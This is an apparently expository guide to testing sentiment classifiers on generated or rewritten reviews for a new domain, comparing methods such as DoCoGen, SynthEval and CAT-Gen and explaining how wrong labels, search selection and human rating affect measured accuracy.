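| Domain | Turn this into a passenger's review of one flight. Replace the product, its parts and its uses. | Write a passenger's review of one flight. |
| Sentiment | Keep the overall opinion, and keep each complaint or compliment as strong as it is. | The passenger is dissatisfied overall. |
| Length | Stay within ten words of the original. | Write about 90 words. |
| Aspects | Give each point one counterpart, in the same order. | Complain about a lost suitcase. Mention the ground staff favourably. |
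| Register | Keep the tone, spelling and punctuation. | Write like someone typing on a phone, with no closing summary. |
| Limits | Change nothing else. If a point has no sensible counterpart, return "no match". | Describe what happened instead of giving a verdict. Use the words "belt", "Tuesday" and "voucher". |

An invented kitchen review might read, "Lid doesn't fit and the handle gets so hot you need a towel. Heats evenly, I'll give it that." A good rewrite would be "Seat doesn't recline and the vent blows so cold you need a coat. Left on time, I'll give it that." The right-hand column could yield a review that no kitchen review would have led to, such as "Two hours at the belt on Tuesday and my case was still in Frankfurt. Lovely woman at the desk, but a £10 voucher?"

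The values in the right-hand column should change from one review to the next. The tester can draw lengths, aspects and seed words from the airline's thousands of unlabelled reviews. Those reviews have no sentiment labels, so an even split of sentiments is a reasonable default, as long as the tester reweights the result later. For rewrites, the tester should report the number of "no match" replies, just as they should report the number of rewrites that DoCoGen's filter removes.

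### How closely a model follows the requested sentiment

A model asked to write as a dissatisfied passenger may not produce a negative text. *SENSESHIFT* asked nine models to replace a randomly chosen sentence in a text with one that had a given sentiment score between −1 and 1. It scored the replacements with VADER, which rates sentiment using a word list and a few rules. The best model, the open-weight OSS-120B, produced the right class (positive, neutral or negative) for 64% of sentences in reviews and 66% in stories. GPT-4o-mini did so for 49% and 54%.

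These figures probably understate how well a model would do for the airline. Writing a review that is simply "positive" or "negative" is less demanding than matching a number on a scale, and a model has more space to express sentiment in a whole review than in one sentence. The researchers acknowledge that VADER misses implied sentiment, so a subtle complaint would count as a failure. They also didn't test the strongest models.

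When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for negative, neutral or positive story endings, it wrote endings that were more positive than requested, even for the negative ones. Adding "very" to the request made little difference, and the sentiment scores rarely reached either extreme. OSS-120B's errors were largest when the target was strongly negative. A set of airline reviews meant to be furious may therefore contain many that express only mild annoyance. If the classifier does worse on negative reviews than on positive ones, the generator is one possible reason.

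Rewriting should suffer less from this because the model has the original complaint to match. The researchers also found that their prompts worked better when the model could see the sentence it was replacing than when they blanked it out. DoCoGen lacks this advantage because it masks the words it replaces.

### A test set that GPT-4o moved to new domains

In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) used prompted rewriting on a large scale, though for toxicity instead of sentiment. They took four benchmarks that test whether language models produce harmful text and had GPT-4o rewrite the inputs for finance, social media, sports and chemical engineering. They instructed it to keep harmful inputs harmful and neutral ones neutral. A second model, Claude 3 Haiku, compared the harmful rewrites with their originals and rated their quality from 1 to 5. Average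 ratings ranged from 3.54 to 4.54. ToxiGen, a benchmark of implied hate speech, had the lowest ratings, which suggests that implied harm is harder to move to a new domain than explicit harm. Reviews that complain without using a negative word are probably also harder to move.

Five language models then responded to the inputs, and the benchmarks' own classifiers scored the responses. On RealToxicityPrompts, the classifier labeled a significantly smaller share of responses as toxic in each of the four new domains. Gugg and colleagues conclude that technical vocabulary keeps the classifier from detecting toxicity. That may be right, but GPT-4o could also have softened the inputs, or the five models could have answered them more politely. The study did not include same-domain rewrites, which would have shown how much of the drop came from GPT-4o's editing alone.

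The largest shift described in the paper was for ToxiGen's neutral sentences, where moving them to finance or chemical engineering gave an odds ratio of about 7.2. The researchers describe this as an increase in harmful classifications, but by the paper's own convention a ratio above 1 means a decrease, so the direction is unclear. They also checked only the harmful rewrites, because they considered errors in the neutral ones less important for safety, so no ratings show whether the neutral sentences stayed neutral. Similarly, an airline tester who checks only the rewritten complaints would not know whether the rewritten compliments were still compliments.

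### SynthEval: generating freely and keeping the disagreements

With free generation, a tester can produce far more text than anyone could label. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, used a second model to choose which texts to examine. They tested two sentiment classifiers, a large RoBERTa model already trained on 15 sentiment datasets and the smaller DistilBERT. These scored 92.4% and 91.0% respectively on the validation set of SST-2, a collection of short film-review texts.

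The method has three stages:

1. The researchers sampled 100,000 sentences from IMDB film reviews and took five words from each. LLaMA2 7B, a general language model, continued each set of five words, and a separate program kept only the first sentence of the output. The result was 100,000 new sentences without labels.
2. LLaMA2 then classified the same sentences, with four worked examples in its prompt. For each sentence, the researchers compared its probability for a label with the classifier's. They kept the 10,000 sentences where the two differed most.
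3. People read through those 10,000, helped by counts of frequent phrases, and looked for constructions that kept causing trouble. They turned 12 patterns into templates, whose sentences have known labels.

Some of the resulting templates, with one noun and adjective filled in:

| Template sentence | Right label | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I thought this book was awful. I was wrong. | positive | 10.17% | 2.78% |
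| I thought this book was nice. I was wrong. | negative | 57.29% | 44.84% |
| I don't think this book is awful. | positive | 70.52% | 46.92% |
| I was blown away by this book. | positive | 98.80% | 0.00% |
| This book is a perfect little atrocity | negative | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The fall from 92.4% to 10.17% is large, and it is solid evidence about one construction. The model evidently responds to "awful" and not to the retraction. But the 12,699 sentences behind the figure all test that same construction, using combinations of 83 nouns, 17 adjectives and what must be nine wordings of "I was wrong".

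These tests also reveal little about the effect of domain. Negation, retraction and idiom cause trouble in reviews of anything, and all the seed words came from film reviews. Zhao and colleagues suspect that critics move from praise to blame more often than the reverse, which would explain why the second template is easier than the first. If so, the failure depends partly on the training texts. A tester could check the effect of domain by filling the noun slot with "pan" in one run and "flight" in another; if the accuracy is the same, the errors come from the construction.

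The 10,000 sentences in the second stage are useful for finding errors, but not for estimating how common they are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6,000 of the 100,000 sentences, and 4,000 of those errors are in the selected 10,000. Its accuracy is 94% overall and 60% on the selection. Neither number can be calculated from the other, so someone has to label a random sample of the full 100,000 to estimate overall accuracy.

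Selection by disagreement also misses errors that both models make. If LLaMA2 and the RoBERTa model give a sentence the same wrong label, no human reads it. LLaMA2 scored 93.0% on SST-2, barely better than the RoBERTa model, so it makes many mistakes too.

### Changing the style instead of the topic

*DecodingTrust*, a 2023 evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, went in another direction. Its researchers wanted text unlike anything in the models' training data but couldn't see that data, so they made unusual text themselves. They took the 872 sentences of the SST-2 development set and used an existing paraphrasing method to restyle them as tweets, Shakespeare, Bible verses and romantic poetry. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports these accuracies for the stronger version of each style:

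| Version of the sentences | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.65% | 94.38% |
| Tweet | 80.96% | 90.60% |
| Romantic poetry | 69.27% | 85.78% |
| Shakespeare | 64.56% | 83.14% |
| Bible | 63.07% | 83.14% |

When a film review is rewritten in another style, it is still about a film, but the words that carry the opinion are among the first to change. In one biblical version, "fun" becomes "a pleasure to all flesh". Moving from kitchen reviews to airline reviews changes the things under review, while an opinion word like "poor" can stay. Real domains usually differ in both subject and style, so an airline that collects complaints from social media might want a tweet version of its test. A Shakespearean version would be useful only as a sign of how much the classifier depends on modern wording.

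Part of the loss may come from the rewrites. The paraphraser had a cautious setting, which always picks the most probable word, and a freer one, which sometimes picks less probable words and so moves further toward the target style. For Shakespeare, GPT-3.5 scored 80.05% under the cautious setting and 64.56% under the freer one. This drop could mean that the style got harder to read or that the rewrites lost the original sentiment. Unfamiliarity with the style accounts for some of the drop, since GPT-3.5 reached 67.70% on the freer version with eight worked examples in ordinary English and 74.20% with eight in Shakespearean English.

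*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that ran 46 safety, security and privacy tests on 121 language models, using the same rewritten sentences to test out-of-distribution robustness. According to the platform's documentation, each model first classifies the original sentences. It then classifies ten altered versions of every sentence it got right (eight restyled, one with typing errors and one with Shakespearean word swaps), and its score is the share of these versions it labels correctly. The 20 models with the best overall results scored between 82.4 and 91.6 on this test.

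GPT-4 averaged 87.9% accuracy on the same ten kinds of alteration in 2023, under a stricter count that included sentences it had misclassified before they were altered. GPT-5 scores 89.5% on the platform. That is very little progress for such a simple task, and one explanation is that some altered sentences no longer match their labels, so no model can get them all right. The documentation gives a possible example, in which the original "You wo n't not like roger" becomes "Ye won't like roger" in the poetic version, reversing the meaning. The column of originals may be mixed up, though, since another entry there contains "liketh". In either case, someone should read the pairs before attributing the remaining ten points to a weakness in the models.

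### Repetitive, obvious and familiar text

If a model gets the same instruction each time for 500 negative airline reviews, many of them will probably describe a delayed flight and an indifferent crew. The 500 reviews then carry much less information than 500 real ones would, and a margin of error that treats them as independent will be too narrow. To reduce this repetition, Zhao and colleagues used seed words and let LLaMA2 sample from its full range of possible next words instead of only the most likely ones. Varying the imagined writer and the aspects each review covers should also help.

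Generated texts can vary in subject and still be uniform in sentiment. *DSIPA* (2026) detects machine-written text by how its sentiment changes when the text is reworded. Across five domains, the scores of machine-written texts clustered tightly, while those of human texts spread more widely. An airline passenger may be furious about the luggage and charmed by the pilot within two lines, but a generated review is more likely to keep one even tone, which makes it easier to classify. The specification above asks for one favourable point in a negative review partly to make the tone less even.

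Generated reviews may also state their sentiment too plainly. A model prompted for a negative review can write "I was extremely disappointed", which a classifier trained on kitchen reviews will easily label correctly. This can happen even when the generated reviews drift toward mildness, because a mild complaint can still be obvious. One way to check is to run a simple word-list scorer such as VADER on both the labelled kitchen reviews and their airline rewrites. If it is much more accurate on the rewrites, they state their sentiment more plainly than the originals.

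Repeated revision can make this worse. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model rewrite a text until a classifier changes its label, giving the model feedback after each attempt. In one example, the model had to revise the second of two sentences so that it contradicted the first. The sentence began as eight words about a man making designs in the dirt. By the fourth round it had 46 words, described someone cleaning a carpet indoors, and included the comment that this was "in total contradiction to the original scene". The classifier still labelled it neutral. A tester who keeps asking for "more negative" text until it reaches a target score could end up with similar prose.

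Stock phrases are a smaller problem, but easy to overlook. If 40 of 100 positive reviews contain "exceeded my expectations", the measured accuracy depends heavily on how the classifier treats that phrase. Listing the most common phrases in the generated set and comparing them with the airline's unlabelled reviews takes a few minutes. If the instruction bans the most overused phrases, others usually take their place, so it's worth repeating the count.

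The generator should also be unrelated to the classifier under test. If both come from the same base model, or the classifier was trained on text from the generator, the test reviews will be closer to the classifier's training data than real reviews are, and the score is likely to be too high. SynthEval has a related weakness, because LLaMA2 both wrote the sentences and served as the reference. If LLaMA2 gets an idiom's meaning wrong when writing a sentence, it may make the same error when classifying that sentence.

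*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) took two precautions that carry over well. It tested a measure of text quality on passages that a language model had deliberately damaged, and the model that did the editing was different from the one inside the measure. It also had the editing model harmlessly paraphrase the same number of sentences in other passages, to separate the effect of the damage from the effect of editing. For the airline, the equivalent of this control is to have the generator turn the review of a pan into a review of a kettle. That replaces about as much text as turning it into a review of a flight, so it is a fairer control than a light paraphrase.

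## Searching for the domain that makes the classifier fail

An airline knows which domain it has to test, but a company that sells a sentiment classifier to all kinds of customers has to choose the domains itself. It can sample domains by picking a set in advance and reporting accuracy on all the reviews generated for them, or it can search by generating reviews in many domains and keeping the ones that the classifier gets wrong. Searching finds failures faster, but the rate at which it finds them is not the classifier's error rate.

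*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) described an early search of this kind. At the time, programs that tried to make a text classifier err usually replaced words with near-synonyms, sometimes clumsily. In one example quoted in the paper, a man's "day off" became his "nowadays off". CAT-Gen instead changes the product under review. Wang and colleagues assumed that a product's category does not affect whether a review is positive, so a review of a knife could become a review of a phone case and keep its label.

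### How CAT-Gen works

The generator has an encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into a sentence. The decoder also receives a second list of numbers, $c$, which represents the product category.

1. **Copying.** The generator learns to reproduce ordinary reviews. For a review with words $s_1, \dots, s_T$, training minimises
$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1};\, c, z)$$
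where $c$ is the review's true category. Separately, the researchers train a second model to recognise the category of a review.
2. **Changing the category.** The researchers replace $c$ with the numbers for another category and adjust the decoder until the category classifier assigns its output to that category. The category classifier itself stays fixed. Picking one definite word at each position would block the training signal, so during this stage the decoder passes on a weighted mixture of words. Training was unstable, and the output sometimes just repeated the input.
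3. **Searching.** For each review, CAT-Gen writes a version in every other category and keeps the one on which the sentiment classifier does worst:
$$a^* = \arg\max_{a' \neq a}\, \bigl[-\log p(y \mid s_{a'})\bigr]$$
Here $a$ is the original category, $s_{a'}$ is the rewrite in category $a'$, $y$ is the original label, and $p(y \mid s_{a'})$ is the probability that the sentiment classifier gives to that label.

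None of these stages checks that a rewrite keeps the original sentiment. The only safeguard is the copying stage, which pulls the decoder toward the original words, but the search works against it. If a rewrite has turned praise into complaint, a good classifier will give the old label a very low probability, and the search will rank that rewrite above the others.

### What the search found

Wang and colleagues used Amazon reviews of at most 25 tokens from ten categories, including electronics, kitchen goods, games and books. The classifier they tested was a convolutional network, which detects short runs of words associated with each label. They trained it on 80,000 positive and 80,000 negative reviews. It scored 91.9% on ordinary test reviews. The classifier and the generator are small and old-fashioned by current standards, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a modern classifier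 would do.

The main experiment tested whether rewrites that fooled one classifier would also fool newly trained ones. The researchers collected 1,000 rewrites that had fooled the original classifier, so its accuracy on them was zero. They then trained another classifier of the same kind and an LSTM, a network that processes words in order and carries information forward from one to the next. For comparison, they did the same with examples from TextFooler and NL-adv, two programs that replace words with near-synonyms.

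| Source of the examples | Accuracy of the retrained classifier | Accuracy of the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| NL-adv | 82.9% | 80.5% |
| CAT-Gen | 49.3% | 51.5% |

When the researchers retrained the classifier, about half of the failures that CAT-Gen had caused disappeared, compared with more than 80% of those from the word-replacement programs. The failures that disappeared were specific to one training run. Wang and colleagues take the greater durability of CAT-Gen's failures as evidence that its attacks are more natural and meaningful.

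Adding CAT-Gen examples to the training data, with the original labels, raised accuracy on held-out CAT-Gen examples from 49.3% to 92.5%. The improvement was almost entirely limited to CAT-Gen examples. Accuracy went from 91.9% to 92.4% on ordinary reviews, from 84.7% to 84.4% on TextFooler examples, and from 82.9% to 83.4% on NL-adv examples.

### Durable failures or wrong labels

The paper's own showcase of successful attacks gives some reason for doubt. Here are the passages that changed most:

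| New category | Original | Rewrite | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to phone | "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife" | "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle" | positive | negative |
| Book to kitchen | "lacking in good directions" | "covered in good directions" | negative | positive |
| Film to clothing | "good fluffy, southern mystery" | "good fabric, no thin" | positive | negative |

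The first rewrite mentions a "problem", though the original mentions no fault in the knife. The second turns a complaint about the directions into something like praise. The labels may still be defensible, since the first rewrite opens with "amazing case" and the second with "not as helpful as i wanted". But the generator added words to both that support the classifier's prediction. The third rewrite is too garbled to have an obvious label.

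Wang and colleagues describe their attributes as label-invariant "by definition", and the paper reports no human check of the rewrites. This matters for the durability result because, if a rewrite has changed the sentiment, every sound classifier will be marked wrong on it, including the retrained copy and the LSTM. So when several classifiers are marked wrong on the same example, they may share a weakness, or the example may have the wrong label.

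CAT-Gen's durability may come partly from wrong labels, but this is an inference, and the paper doesn't contain the data to settle it. Even a small share of wrong labels could produce many of the apparent failures. Suppose 6 in every 100 rewrites change sentiment but keep their original labels, and the classifier is right on 92% of all texts. It will be marked wrong on about 5.5 of those 6, because its correct answers don't match the old labels, and on about 7.5 of the other 94, which it misclassifies. Wrong labels would then account for about 42% of the apparent failures.

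A retrained classifier will "fail" again on nearly all of that 42%. If it repeats only 16% of the genuine errors, about the rate for the word-replacement programs, its accuracy on the collected failures will be about 49%, almost exactly the figure for CAT-Gen. A 6% rate of changed labels could therefore explain the whole difference, even if CAT-Gen's genuine failures were no more likely than the other programs' to persist after retraining. The 6% is chosen to fit, but it isn't unreasonably high. People found the intended sentiment in DoCoGen's rewrites eight percentage points less often than in untouched reviews, and DoCoGen is newer and uses a much stronger language model.

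Wrong labels could also explain the training result. If the generator often puts "only problem" into reviews labeled positive, a classifier trained on those reviews can learn to label reviews with that phrase as positive. It will then improve on text from the same generator but not on other text. A classifier that had learned to ignore harmless quirks of the generator would show the same pattern, so the training result doesn't show whether the labels are wrong either.

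The measurements of text quality don't help much. CAT-Gen's rewrites overlapped less with their originals than the other programs' did, scoring 38.8 against 68.9 and 64.3 on a 100-point measure of shared phrases. The paper reasonably counts this as diversity, but more rewriting means more chances to lose the original opinion. It also calls the rewrites more fluent, based on their probability under three language models. They scored best under two of the models, but TextFooler's rewrites scored slightly better under the third.

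### Other searches that changed the label

Research on other attacks makes the suspicion more plausible. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) attacked sentiment classifiers with several programs, then tried the resulting texts on BERT, which the attacks had not targeted. Texts from a program called TYC fooled BERT most often, and those from TextFooler least often. The researchers also asked people for the sentiment of 50 texts from each program at its strongest setting. The answers matched the original label 69% of the time for TextFooler but only 33% for TYC, where the rest were split between the opposite label and "cannot tell". So the attack that carried over best to a new classifier also spoiled the label most often. However, TYC's texts were also less natural, which could have caused BERT's errors on its own, and three programs are too few to establish a pattern.

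*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a similar problem in a larger survey of 378 people. Participants gave the intended label to 88.8% of original reviews but only 71.9% of texts that had fooled a classifier. For two of the nine attacks, the figure was 55.4%, barely better than guessing. TextFooler again did well, at 85.9%. This suggests that most of its successes are real classifier errors, which would fit with their tendency to disappear when the classifier is retrained.

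Tuning a model to fool a classifier seems to cause much of the label change in generated texts. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small human check in which a paraphrasing model kept the original label every time. After the same model was tuned to produce texts that a classifier would get wrong, it kept the label in only 59% of cases. *TCAB* (2022) gives an example from a collection of automated attacks in which "enthusiastic" replaces "amateurish", a swap that can change the correct label as well as the classifier's answer.

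Filtering can remove most of what a search finds. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the benchmark in *Adversarial GLUE* by attacking text classifiers. Their attacks on classifiers of the short film-review texts in SST-2 succeeded 63.5% of the time on average, but only 6.5% after filtering. Wrong labels account for only part of this drop, because the researchers first discarded texts that failed to fool other classifiers or had too many changed words. But across all the benchmark's tasks, human annotators then rejected around 20–30% of the remaining texts because the label had changed, and a further 30–40% because they couldn't agree on one. A tester who keeps only the apparent failures that two classifiers share, without asking people to check the labels, will probably keep many texts that neither classifier got wrong.

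### What searching does to the error rate

Even if every label is right, a search will make the classifier look worse than it is, because each extra domain gives it another chance to make mistakes.

With ten categories, CAT-Gen writes up to nine rewrites of each review. If the classifier misclassifies each rewrite 8% of the time, the errors are independent, and no category is harder than another, the chance that it classifies all nine correctly is $0.92^9 = 0.47$, so the search finds a failure for 53% of reviews. The table shows how this percentage grows with the number of rewrites. It also shows the opposite case, where the classifier gets either all of a review's rewrites right or all of them wrong.

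| Rewrites per review | Reviews with at least one failure, independent errors | Reviews with at least one failure, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 22% | 8% |
| 5 | 34% | 8% |
| 9 | 53% | 8% |

Real errors fall somewhere in between. Nine rewrites of one review share most of their wording, so if the classifier misses the sarcasm in one, it will probably miss it in the others. In CAT-Gen's case the errors seem to have been strongly correlated. Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of categories searched, and it stayed between roughly 78% and 90%, far above the 47% that independent errors would give. Accuracy could also have stayed high because many of the rewrites hardly differed from their originals, since the generator tended to copy.

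The paper adds that accuracy falls close to zero if the tester keeps only the successful attacks. The same generator and classifier can therefore yield an accuracy of nearly 90%, about 78% or nearly zero, depending on how selectively the tester keeps rewrites. None of these is *the* accuracy under domain shift, and a very low figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many rewrites the tester discarded to get it.

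There is a more useful way to look for a worst case, which is to choose one domain for all the reviews instead of a new one for each. Let $e_i(d)$ be 1 if the classifier misreads the rewrite of review $i$ in domain $d$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ reviews,

$$\max_d \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(d) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_d e_i(d).$$

The left side is the error rate in the single worst domain. If that domain is clothing, a clothing shop could have a similar error rate in practice. The right side corresponds to CAT-Gen's search. In the example with independent errors, the left side is about 8% when $n$ is large, and the right side is 53%.

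Small samples inflate the measured error rate of the worst-looking domain. If the tester generates only 100 reviews in each of nine equally hard domains, with a true error rate of 8% everywhere, the worst-looking domain will show an error rate of about 12% by chance. The tester can easily correct for this by generating a new set of reviews in that domain and reporting the error rate on those.

### A search over thousands of topics

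Luck has a much larger effect when there are more domains to choose from. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) searched about 3,200 topics for those on which machine translation goes wrong, rating difficulty from 0 to 100. When they spread 6,000 texts across the topics at random, the topics that ranked as hardest had an apparent difficulty of 35.8 but an actual difficulty of 16.6. With so few texts per topic, one or two unusually hard texts could put an ordinary topic near the top.

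The better method alternates between trying new topics and drawing more texts from whichever topic looks hardest so far. A topic that looked hard by luck then loses its place as more texts come in. After the same 6,000 texts, the topics this method found had an apparent difficulty and an actual difficulty of 23.98. The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because each topic had at most 25 texts and the search had probably used all of them for its top choices. Still, these topics were actually harder than the ones random sampling picked.

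The same experiments show that a search also finds errors in the scoring method. Xu and colleagues used two automatic measures of translation quality. When one of them guided the search, difficulty on that measure rose from 17.3 to 20.1 during the search, but difficulty on the other fell from 6.47 to 5.57. The search was evidently finding texts that the first measure wrongly rated as hard to translate. A sentiment test scores the classifier against the label each generated text is assumed to have, so a search could similarly find the domains where the generator most often changes the sentiment. A company might then conclude that its classifier is weak on clothing reviews when its generator is actually bad at writing them.

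Language models can also propose the domains. In *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 suggests topics, writes questions about each, and is given another model's accuracy on them before suggesting more. Without this feedback, it tended to choose well-known topics that were too easy. GPT-4 may also write wrong answers into the test, so the researchers reduce that risk by giving it Wikipedia articles or a program to compute the answers. Sentiment has no such reference, so a tester has to rely on human readers.

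AutoBencher only accepts topics from a list that the user considers important, a restriction worth copying. Without it, a search for the worst domain can end up at one that doesn't matter to the user, such as reviews of antique farm machinery. The software company could limit its search to the industries its customers work in.

### What a search can establish

A single failure is enough to show that failures exist, provided that people agree on the label. The company can then say that its classifier misreads some clothing reviews, and show one. This claim holds no matter how many rewrites the search tried first.

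To find out how common such failures are, the company needs test examples that weren't selected for failure. For example, if a search produces 30 confirmed failures and 20 of them are clothing reviews that mention returns, the company can generate 500 new clothing reviews that mention returns about as often as real ones do, and report accuracy on all 500. The problem may well turn out to be rare.

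A team should also repeat the search when it replaces the classifier. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, among prompts with the same meaning, the one that gave the worst result often differed between models. The worst domain may well differ between classifiers too, so reusing the old classifier's failures as a permanent test set would probably make the new one look more robust than it is. CAT-Gen's examples illustrate the problem, since the original classifier scored zero on them and a retrained copy got about half of them right.

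## Checking that the sentiment label, the domain and the fluency are right

A wrong test label looks the same as an error by the classifier, and neither DoCoGen's filter nor CAT-Gen's search checks for wrong labels. A tester therefore needs people to read the rewrites, or at least a random sample of them, before drawing any conclusion from the score.

### How wrong labels change the score

Let $a$ be the classifier's true accuracy on the rewrites and $e$ the share of rewrites with the wrong label. With only two labels, the classifier's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

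$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

People who read DoCoGen's test material disagreed with the label 12% of the time for original reviews and 20% of the time for rewrites. If labels were wrong at those rates, a classifier that is right 95% of the time on both would appear to score 84.2% on the originals and 77.0% on the rewrites. A tester could therefore measure a drop of about 7 points even though the classifier is equally good at both.

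Solving for $a$ gives the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

The formula gives back the 95% for an observed 77.0% with $e$ at 20%. It assumes that each text's right label is one of two, and that $e$ is the same in the whole test set as in the sample that people checked. It also assumes that the classifier is no more likely to misread a mislabelled text than any other. This last assumption is the least plausible, since a rewrite with muddled sentiment is more likely to have the wrong label and harder to classify.

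Suppose 80 of 100 rewrites have the right label, and the classifier correctly classifies 96% of those but only 70% of the 20 mislabelled ones. Its true accuracy is 90.8% and its observed accuracy is 82.8%. From the observed accuracy, the formula gives a corrected accuracy of 104.7%, which is impossible. A result above 100% suggests either that the classifier is less accurate on mislabelled rewrites or that $e$ is an overestimate.

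A more general version, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, allows for the two kinds of marking error separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it as

$$a = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $p$ is the observed accuracy, $q_1$ is the share of the classifier's correct answers that the labels mark as correct, and $q_0$ is the share of its wrong answers that they mark as wrong. If both equal $1-e$, this is the simple formula again. In the example, $q_1$ is 0.846 and $q_0$ is only 0.348, and the formula correctly gives 90.8%. But the denominator is then just 0.19, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

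The same paper describes an alternative without a denominator, which starts from the human-labelled sample. Say people label 200 of 2,000 rewrites. On those 200, the classifier scores 91% against people's labels and 83% against the inherited ones. On all 2,000, it scores 85% against the inherited labels. The full set therefore seems to be 2 points easier than the sample, and adding those points to 91% gives an estimate of 93%. The full method first multiplies the 2 points by a weight, which it chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a test set of a few hundred texts, it's simpler to have people label everything and use their labels.

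### What people made of DoCoGen's rewrites

Calderon and colleagues took 20 reviews, five from each of four domains, and had DoCoGen write three rewrites of each. For comparison they added 20 texts from a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator that compresses text into a list of numbers and writes new text from such lists. It had learned from labelled reviews in all four domains, and the researchers told it which domain and sentiment to produce. Five raters with nearly native English read everything:

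| | About the intended domain | Read with the intended label | Logical and grammatical (1–5) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 99% | 88% | 4.73 | 0.10 |
| DoCoGen | 93% | 80% | 4.01 | 0.17 |
| Variational autoencoder | 90% | 46% | 2.11 | 0.54 |

For the last column, the researchers counted the changes the raters had to make before each text made sense, and even the original reviews needed some.

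The autoencoder's texts had the right sentiment label 46% of the time, which is no better than chance with two possible labels. One of its "positive" kitchen reviews begins "broken broken after a broken set of my mother". Yet 90% of its texts were about the right domain, so a tester who checked only the domain would have accepted a test set with useless labels.

The 88% for original reviews must be a share of the 100 individual ratings, because a majority vote on 20 reviews could only produce a multiple of 5%. Some of the other 12% may be mistakes by single raters on clear reviews. If all of it is, and raters make mistakes equally often on rewrites, the same algebra as before gives $(0.20 - 0.12)/(1 - 0.24)$, or 10.5%, as the share of rewrites whose sentiment really changed. A classifier with 95% accuracy would then score 95% on the originals and 85.5% on the rewrites. The apparent drop is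 between 7 and 10 points, depending on whether the raters or the labels were wrong about the originals.

Raters in other studies disagreed with the labels of real reviews about as often. Xu and colleagues found that people gave 86% of 50 unaltered reviews their original label and 6% the opposite label, and judged 7% impossible to tell. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, raters agreed with the original label for 88.8% of unaltered texts. It is therefore not sensible to aim for 100% label preservation, and a figure for rewrites means little unless the same raters have also labelled originals.

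Sixty rewrites is also a small sample. If they were independent, the margin of error on the 80% would be about 10 points either way. But rewrites of the same review tend to share errors, as when DoCoGen turned one passenger's complaint about an uncomfortable seat into praise in all three versions. In the worst case, the margin is nearly 18 points. Presumably only five of the 60 went from kitchen to airline. Hong and colleagues got 87.5% for DoCoGen, also from a small sample.

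This uncertainty carries straight over into any corrected score. Suppose a tester observes 77% accuracy and borrows $e$ from the DoCoGen study instead of measuring it:

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 83.8% |
| 15% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 104.0% |

The classifier could be mediocre or excellent. To estimate an $e$ of around 10% to within 3 percentage points, a tester needs to check almost 400 rewrites, each of a different review.

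### A procedure for human raters

The following steps take their details mostly from the crowdsourced study by Xu and colleagues, with some additions for domain shift.

1. **Mix the texts.** Draw rewrites at random, not just those the classifier got wrong. Add the originals and some same-domain rewrites, and shuffle. Hide each text's origin, its intended label and the classifier's prediction. No rater should see two versions of one review, because remembering the first would influence how they read the second.
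2. **Ask about sentiment, domain and fluency separately.** For sentiment, offer "positive", "negative" and "cannot tell". For domain, offer a list that includes the source domain and "could be more than one", since a yes-or-no question about airlines lets vague texts through. For fluency, ask how natural the text reads. Xu and colleagues showed only the altered text for the sentiment and fluency questions, so that the original couldn't suggest an answer.
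3. **Screen the raters.** Xu and colleagues labelled a tenth of the texts themselves as control questions. Raters had to get at least 80% right in a quiz of ten, and then stay above 80% on controls hidden among the real questions, one to a page of ten.
4. **Use at least three raters for each text, and report how well they agree.** If a rater slips on 12% of clear texts at random, a majority of three will be wrong on only about 4%. If the majority still disagrees with the label as often as single raters do, the texts themselves are ambiguous or mislabelled.
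5. **Fix a rule for discarding texts before running the classifier.** One reasonable rule is to keep a text if at least two of three raters read the intended sentiment, at least two place it in the intended domain, and at most one finds it very unnatural.

Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.55 for 90 native English speakers who labelled generated texts. If two raters each call half of the texts positive, a kappa of 0.55 means that they agree on about 78% of them. The raters in the study took 45 minutes on average to label 15 texts. At that pace, three ratings for each of 400 rewrites would take 60 hours. Short reviews should go faster than some of the study's texts, which included pairs of sentences whose logical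 relationship the raters had to judge.

The fluency threshold should be low, because passengers often write badly and the classifier has to handle what they write. In Xu and colleagues' study, people rated only 72% of the unaltered reviews natural and another 22% somewhat natural, so a tester who kept only "natural" texts would throw out more than a quarter of genuine reviews.

Discarding disputed texts also makes the test easier, because the remaining texts have obvious sentiment. As with DoCoGen's filter, dropping both members of a pair when either fails keeps the comparison between domains fair, although both accuracies will be higher than on real reviews. Reporting the accuracy under both a stricter and a looser rule also helps.

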